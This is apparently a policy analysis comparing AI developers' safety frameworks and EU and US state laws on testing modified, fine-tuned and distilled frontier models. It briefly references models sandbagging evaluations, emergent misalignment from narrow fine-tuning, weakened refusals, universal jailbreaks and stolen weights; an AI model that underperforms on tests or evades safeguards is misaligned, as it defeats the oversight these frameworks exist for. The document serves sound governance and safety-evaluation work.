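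Some security researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a good argument for loosening restrictions on abilities that attackers already have, but a much weaker one for loosening them on a Critical model that can do things no downloadable model can.

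OpenAI also has a financial interest in approving customers because, according to Fortune, it sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. It could make its vetting easier to judge by publishing how many applicants it rejects, how many approved accounts it later closes for misuse, and how long it takes to detect that misuse.

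## How other developers' frameworks treat these versions

METR compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine covered how often the company tests its models and seven covered elicitation. Those counts don't show whether a company tests copies fine-tuned for misuse or retests the small models it distils. They are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since issued new versions of their frameworks.

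Anthropic is the best developer to compare with OpenAI because both companies replaced fixed rules on testing with judgements about what attackers can do and whether a model has become much more capable. The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
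|---|---|---|
| Does the developer fine-tune models in capability tests? | It gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will release. | No rule. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. |
| What triggers a new test? | A new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold, if no Safeguards Report deals with the risk. | No trigger for testing as such. Anthropic reports on its models every three to six months, and sooner if a new public model is significantly more capable. |
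| Does the framework cover fine-tuning by customers? | Enabling it can bring a model back under the framework. | No rule. |
| Does it cover distilled or customised versions? | They ordinarily need no further measures if the parent was below High. | No separate rule, but the reports cover every publicly deployed model. Similar models can share an analysis. |

Anthropic's policy leaves the choice of tests to the company's own experts, so Anthropic may run tests that the policy does not require. The policy does not commit the company to fine-tuning copies of its models, but this does not mean Anthropic has decided against doing so.

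### From a testing schedule to a reporting schedule

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had stricter written requirements. It set a three-month interval between tests, reserved 1% of compute for elicitation, and required a sixfold "scaling buffer" so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed these rules. One round of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of greatly underestimating the model's capabilities was low, but a developer that skips such simple techniques is far from measuring what a fine-tuned copy could do.

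Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework required a full assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of post-training enhancements had accumulated. Anthropic said the earlier three-month interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

The six-month rule suited derivative versions much better than the compute rule. A fourfold increase in effective compute, like the doubling in OpenAI's beta framework, is a sensible trigger for a large training run, but fine-tuning and distillation use too little compute to reach it. The six-month rule also covers a series of small updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a rule like Anthropic's would have required at least one full assessment in that time.

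Google DeepMind (2024) also tied its tests to fine-tuning at first, naming progress in fine-tuning as a trigger for new tests in its May 2024 framework. The company's current summary, *Frontier Safety*, describes protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That phrase could include updates after release, but it gives no interval, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether a test is overdue.

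In version 2.0, Anthropic also gave up the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. It promised instead to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would improve a model's performance. OpenAI adopted a very similar standard six months later. Anthropic named both abandoned rules in its changelog and gave its reasons, including that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. OpenAI wrote no similar entry about misuse-tuned copies, and that omission was much of Adler's complaint.

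Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each model, the report must include capability evaluations and their results. But the policy doesn't require new results for each report, and it doesn't say when an updated model counts as a different one. Anthropic could apparently rely on a test run before a model's last few updates, if it was willing to defend that in public.

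The reports can also appear months after a release. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 February that covers its models as of 2 January, the longest delay the policy allows. A model released on 3 January would not be in it, and the next report might not come out until 1 August, almost seven months after the release. Anthropic also publishes system cards with its releases, so readers might not have to wait that long for test results.

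Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Comparing the new model with all of these earlier models should in principle catch small increases that add up. However, an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, so if Anthropic issued a card with every update, each card could raise the baseline a little, and ten small improvements might never trigger the separate analysis. This is a gap only if some cards carry over results from an earlier model instead of containing a full set of tests.

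A public model that refuses less but is no more capable doesn't trigger the separate analysis either. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has the same weakness in its rule on updates and distilled models.

Anthropic's policy now gives test results less power to stop a release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, although it says it may also pause in others. Otherwise, its leadership weighs risks against benefits. A worrying score from a copy fine-tuned for misuse would therefore have created a stronger obligation to pause under the old policy, although neither version clearly required Anthropic to make such a copy.

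### Stolen and modified weights

Anthropic hasn't explained why its policy has no rule on copies fine-tuned for misuse, but a change it made in May 2025 suggests a possible reason. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, must protect against. The standard is based on a weapons scenario in which large numbers of people get access to a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every request, than through theft.

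If Anthropic is right about this, a helpful-only version is the natural thing to test, by the same reasoning as OpenAI's argument from access.

The argument is much weaker at Anthropic's higher threshold, for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's example attacker is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs. Wallace and colleagues gave the simulated attacker who fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly the same budget. Anthropic recommends that developers at this level make a strong argument that even such a team would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, "including via stolen or modified model weights".

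A developer could argue this by showing either that the team would be unable to steal the weights or that it would still fail after stealing and retraining the model. Anthropic mostly has the first argument in mind, since it expects developers to need security roughly at SL4, a demanding level on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. The second argument would need evidence from a misuse-tuned copy. If the team might obtain the weights, a confident claim that the model is below the threshold would also need such evidence.

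Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. The policy's mention of modified weights is still useful because it gives outside reviewers a good reason to ask Anthropic what a retrained copy of its strongest model could do.

Anthropic's policy mentions distillation only in the changelog, as something outsiders do to copy a model. In 2024, Anthropic dropped protection against distillation attacks from its lower security standard because models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it. That change did not concern small models that Anthropic might distil and sell itself, which the Risk Reports must cover in the same way as any other public model.

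Anthropic can analyse similar models together, but only "with appropriate justification". That is better than OpenAI's footnote 6, which requires none. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2", and covers the others in a separate section. This seems reasonable, as long as Anthropic explains there why the other models are no more dangerous.

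It is harder to tell whether the reports must cover customised versions for restricted customers. The August report covers Mythos 5, which went to selected defenders. But the policy doesn't define "publicly deployed", which is an odd description of Claude Gov because only customers in classified settings can use it. Their use isn't internal to Anthropic either. Anthropic could fix this by stating that the reports cover every model it supplies to anyone outside the company, with redactions where secrecy requires them.

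### Frameworks that look for the most capable models

The rest of the comparison covers Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Microsoft's framework has the same title as OpenAI's second policy but is a separate document.

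For each framework, the table gives one general rule or principle that matters for derivative versions. These rules alone don't show whether a company fine-tunes copies for its tests or has separate provisions for customers' versions, so if the table doesn't mention one of these practices, that doesn't mean the company has ruled it out.

| Developer and version | General rule or principle |
|---|---|
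| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Detect dangerous capability levels throughout the model's lifecycle. |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Manage frontier capabilities that could lead to catastrophe through chemical or biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Identify highly capable models early, and impose no requirements on less capable ones. |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Do not deploy Amazon's own frontier models above set risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. |
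| xAI, June 2026 | Assess models for abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. |

The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework had the same principle. A separate, broader programme governs less capable models. This saves a lot of work, because most distilled models are well behind the frontier and there is little point in running a full set of weapons tests on each.

If Microsoft sorted models by general ability alone, it could miss a small model that had become outstanding at hacking, as gpt-oss-safeguard did at labelling. A short test for each dangerous skill would deal with this without bringing every small model under the full framework.

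Meta used to draw its boundary in a similar place. Version 1.1 of its earlier framework covered forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Read literally, that excludes most distilled models, including any that are better than their parent at something dangerous. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the replacement, which Meta calls "significantly updated and more rigorous", along with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark.

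The question about misuse-tuned copies is especially important for Meta because it has released the weights of many of its models. For those models, it can't argue that attackers have no access to fine-tuning.

xAI's three categories fit the evidence on derivative versions surprisingly well. Compression can change a model's abuse potential, training on insecure code its propensities, and specialist training on hacking its dual-use capabilities. A company that ran even a brief test in each category on every new version would have a fair chance of noticing all of these changes.

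But categories have limited use without a rule on when to test, and METR found no rule on elicitation or testing frequency in the xAI framework it examined. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from that period, made a very weak commitment, describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". xAI has since revised its framework twice. The first revision, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), came out on 31 December and was meant to comply with California's new law.

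The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework an improvement, mainly because of a new class of capability levels and a higher security standard, but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism is particularly relevant to updates. A company usually announces a new flagship, so outsiders know when to ask for test results, but they may not notice a change to an existing model.

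### Models that customers tune through another company

Some customers fine-tune a model through a company that did not develop it. Amazon offers this for Claude 3 Haiku, and Microsoft offers it for GPT-5. In these cases, it isn't obvious whose framework should cover the tuned version.

Amazon's central promise covers frontier models "developed by Amazon". On that wording, a dangerous version of Claude would be Anthropic's responsibility, even if Amazon ran the service that trained it. Anthropic has no specific rule on customers' fine-tuning, but it requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with that policy. That review would be a good time to ask for a test of a few deliberately misused copies.

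Anthropic has also promised to maintain the protections it describes in a Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy changes. If it opened a stronger model to fine-tuning and the model's refusals became less reliable, this promise should lead to some disclosure, but generally not until the next report, by which time customers might have been using the service for months.

None of this is urgent for an old, small model like Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5 is a more serious case because OpenAI treats it as High in biology. OpenAI and Microsoft could remove most of the uncertainty by agreeing which of them tests what customers can train, and announcing it.

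Amazon's treatment of its own models is more encouraging. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon tests its Nova models with "maximal capability assessments" and adds safeguards before deploying any that reach its thresholds. "Maximal" sounds close to what Adler asked for, but the word alone doesn't establish whether Amazon fine-tunes the models for these tests.

Amazon has applied the framework to Nova 2 Lite, which customers can fine-tune through reinforcement learning on graded outputs. It tested the model's capabilities in weapons, hacking and automated AI research, using benchmarks, expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people. At least one developer has therefore seriously assessed a "Lite" model. To assess the fine-tuning service, Amazon would also need to know how much customers' training could increase those capabilities.

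### What outside grades can tell us

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. It didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon.

These grades are a poor guide to which company has the best rules on modified models. Anthropic comes first even though its policy has no rule on misuse-tuned copies or customers' fine-tuning, while OpenAI at least mentions both. The framework grade combines four indicators, so a company can easily do well despite a gap in one narrow area. The framework grades might also lead a reader to expect a larger difference in how well Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess risk, but the institute gave all three a C+ in its separate category for risk assessment.

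The index does support a broader worry about voluntary promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. OpenAI dropped its promise to test fine-tuned copies in the same way, through a revision it was free to make.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. These criteria are better than a single letter grade for finding a missing clause, but the study predates the 2026 rewrites.

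These comparisons cannot establish whether a company ran a particular test, because that requires seeing its internal evidence. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports, including the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic also plans to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could check whether the reports came out on time, but would have nothing to check on copies tuned for misuse unless Anthropic first made a commitment about them.

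Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, the framework would do little about the helpful-only and misuse-tuned copies that a developer keeps for its own tests.

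## What the law requires for modified and distilled models

A developer can revise a voluntary policy at any time, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Since then, binding rules on frontier models have taken effect in the European Union and California, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. Under these laws, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends mostly on how much computing power went into it.

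| Law | Date of effect | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | Attorney General, with the same maximum penalties as New York |

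Only the EU or California could have taken enforcement action so far. The AI Act as adopted gave providers of general-purpose models a further year, until August 2026, before the Commission could fine them.

### The developer's own versions in the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

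A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it can't base that argument on refusals or filters. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must assess.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. It reads the word "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation and quantization make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under this reading, each of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o was still GPT-4o. For models subject to it, the duty to assess systemic risk is continuous, so it covers every update, even when no one suspects a rise in capability.

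In footnote 6, OpenAI presumes that a model derived from a cleared one ordinarily needs nothing more. Under the guidelines, by contrast, the derived version stays within the duty, and the provider has to decide how much assessment is proportionate. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider could still conclude, usually correctly, that a quantized copy needs only a quick check.

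Distilled models fit this scheme less well. A student model with its own large pre-training run looks like a separate model, which would have to qualify for the systemic-risk class by itself. The Commission's mention of distillation suggests that it wants to cover students along with their teachers, but a provider could dispute this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

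### Outside modifiers and the one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

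Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵.

- **A fine-tune with 1% of the original compute** takes 9 × 10²³ operations. An outside company that does this ordinarily doesn't become a provider, and it has no duty under these rules to test the result.
- **A fine-tune with 40%** takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The outside company becomes the provider of a new model, which the Commission presumes to have systemic risk because the original did. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks and evaluate the model itself.

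If the original developer did either of these fine-tunes, it would still have the same model and the same continuing duties.

If the outside company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the original model took to train, the threshold for a model derived from one with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, that is less than 4% of the original compute. A company that used 5% would therefore count as a provider only if it didn't know the original figure, so it has a good reason to ask for it.

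Computing power is a poor measure of the changes that matter most for safety. Emergent misalignment and weakened refusals can both result from training on a few thousand examples or fewer, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that outside modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. Because that threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous fine-tune as a new model, but the FAQ's description makes this look unlikely in practice.

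The original provider therefore keeps the main responsibility for smaller fine-tunes. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible partly because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those changes would affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes, at least in general terms. A provider that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk knows that outsiders will fine-tune it, which is a good argument for running tests like those on gpt-oss whenever such weights are published.

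When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it isn't obvious who is modifying the model. The Commission decides this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. Customers never hold the weights, so the models they fine-tune might legally count as versions of the developer's model. The developer's continuous duty would then cover thousands of customer models, and the most practical way to meet it would be to test a few copies of the base model fine-tuned for misuse. Responsibility is less clear for GPT-5, which customers fine-tune through Microsoft.

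### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires evaluation but does not prescribe the methods in detail. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company does so.

The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and scaffolding as examples of suitable techniques. Testers must be at least as able as the relevant attackers to bring out the model's capabilities. That is close to the standard in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, so a developer could again argue from the access attackers have.

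That argument is harder to make under the code. The code doesn't tie fine-tuning specifically to open weights, and it expects testers to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, both of which Adler gave as reasons for fine-tuning a copy. If OpenAI cleared a model just below a threshold without fine-tuning it, the Commission would have good grounds to ask why it hadn't done so.

The code also allows lighter treatment of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. To use this option, the developer must compare the two models on quick benchmarks and know of no difference in their design, capabilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. Footnote 6 relies on a similar inference from parent to derivative, but the code requires the developer to run benchmarks on the new model first. A distilled model that scored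 no higher than its parent could still fail to qualify if it refused harmful requests less reliably.

### California's SB 53

California sets a higher compute threshold than the EU. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies".

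The invented model from the EU example, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, is just below this threshold. If its developer fine-tuned it with another 1%, the total would be 9.09 × 10²⁵, and California's rules still wouldn't apply. Another 40% would bring the total to 1.26 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model. An outside company that did the same 40% fine-tune would probably not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used". The 40% fine-tune therefore changes the legal position in the EU if an outside company does it, and in California if the original developer does.

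A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

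The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides whether a model qualifies, which leaves it about as much discretion as OpenAI's own rule on updates. But the law also requires the developer to follow its framework, and the penalty clause, as published by Counsel Stack (2026), allows a fine if it doesn't.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber when SB 53 was already in force, and the announcement mentioned no separate assessment. If the parent model's training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI had to report on the variant only if it was "substantially modified". A version with fewer refusals and additional skills seems to fit the ordinary meaning of that phrase, but OpenAI's own criterion for substantial modification would carry a lot of weight.

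The law does not cover most distilled models, because training a student usually takes far less than 10²⁶ operations. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged, so it would be a strained reading to call it a "material modification" of the teacher and count the teacher's compute too. The legislature did find, however, that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

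The law also specifies almost nothing about how to test. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company could comply without ever fine-tuning a copy of its model to test for misuse, as long as it described its approach honestly.

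If a developer does make such a copy, other rules in the law become relevant. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a frontier model, and large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But letting outside evaluators use the copy doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a public report.

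Under the law, "deploying" a model includes making it available to others for modification, so a developer that launches a new frontier model with a fine-tuning API must publish a report. If the developer opens the API months after deploying the model, the law doesn't clearly require another report, because the model is neither new nor modified. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is stronger on this point because enabling fine-tuning can trigger a new review.

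### New York's deleted clause on distilled models

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, originally covered distillation directly. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the signed version applied to models trained from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the computing costs of the distillation exceeded $5 million. A student model that cost $8 million to distil would have counted as a frontier model, however little computing power it took compared with its teacher.

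On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law dropped both the distillation clause and a threshold based on the cost of training. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as California does, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same rule on later fine-tuning.

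The old clause defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could have argued that the law didn't cover a student model much weaker than its teacher overall, even if the student had kept one dangerous skill. Still, the clause would have covered expensive small models without anyone having to decide whether each was a substantially modified version of another model.

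New York could restore some of this coverage without a new statute. The amended Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office might ask large developers to list the models they distil from a frontier model and explain which of them they tested. It would have to justify this as a way of implementing the Act, even though the amendments had just removed distilled models from the definition of a frontier model. California has a slower route, because its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's own definition.

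### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois is the third state with a law of this kind, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, uses the same compute threshold and also requires a report for a substantially modified version.

The reporting duty has no start date of its own, so it presumably begins when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. But a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its safety framework, and Illinois doesn't require that framework until 2028. For the first year, companies can most easily meet the reporting duty by using the frameworks they already publish for California.

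The audit is the more important addition. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks and reports, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

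If OpenAI's 2023 promise had been part of an audited framework, the auditor could have asked for the results from each copy fine-tuned for misuse, which would have settled Adler's doubts about whether the company was keeping it. An auditor can't ask for the results of a test the company never promised, but it could check whether a developer applied its own criterion for substantial modification consistently, for example by comparing ten updates that received no report.

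### Which versions each law reaches

The three American laws are similar enough to share a column.

| Version | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that the developer tunes for misuse in its own tests | The provider must evaluate the original model. The code gives fine-tuning as one technique for doing so. | The developer has no duty to make one. If it does, the rules on internal use and on securing weights can apply. |
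| Model that a customer fine-tunes | Below a third of the original compute, the customer ordinarily has no duties as a provider. With an API, the developer may count as the modifier. | Customers ordinarily have no duties. The developer reports on the model it offers for fine-tuning if that model is new or substantially modified. |
| Update or variant that the developer releases | It is the same model, so the duty to assess systemic risk continues. | The developer must publish a report if the version is substantially modified. |
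| Small model that the developer distils and releases | The guidelines suggest that it belongs to the teacher's lifecycle, but this is open to dispute. | It is probably outside the law unless its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. |

The EU's coverage is broader in every row, partly because its compute threshold is a tenth of the states'. The state laws are more specific about what developers must publish. All three states give government versions such as Claude Gov special treatment by excluding risks from lawful federal activity and letting developers redact reports for national security.

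### Whether the law restores the 2023 promise

No American law requires OpenAI to keep its earlier promise to test copies of its models fine-tuned for misuse, but California's SB 53 would have made it harder to drop the promise quietly if it had applied in April 2025. The law requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same rule. OpenAI would have found it difficult to argue that its new wording on elicitation was a clarification rather than a material change, so omitting it from the change log might have been a legal problem.

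While the promise was in effect, the law would also have let California's Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI had failed to run the tests. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, and OpenAI's revenue is many times higher, so the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

But penalizing companies for broken promises also gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI could reasonably claim that regulators should hold it to its Frontier Governance Framework, which contains no promise of misuse-tuned copies, and that the Preparedness Framework is a separate policy. Even then, the ban on materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk would cover its public statements about the Preparedness Framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

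EU law comes closer to restoring the test itself. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it regardless of the provider's own policy, and the Code of Practice treats fine-tuning as a normal part of a good evaluation. For a model available only through an API, though, the Commission would have to decide whether theft of the weights is realistic enough to require the provider to test for that scenario.
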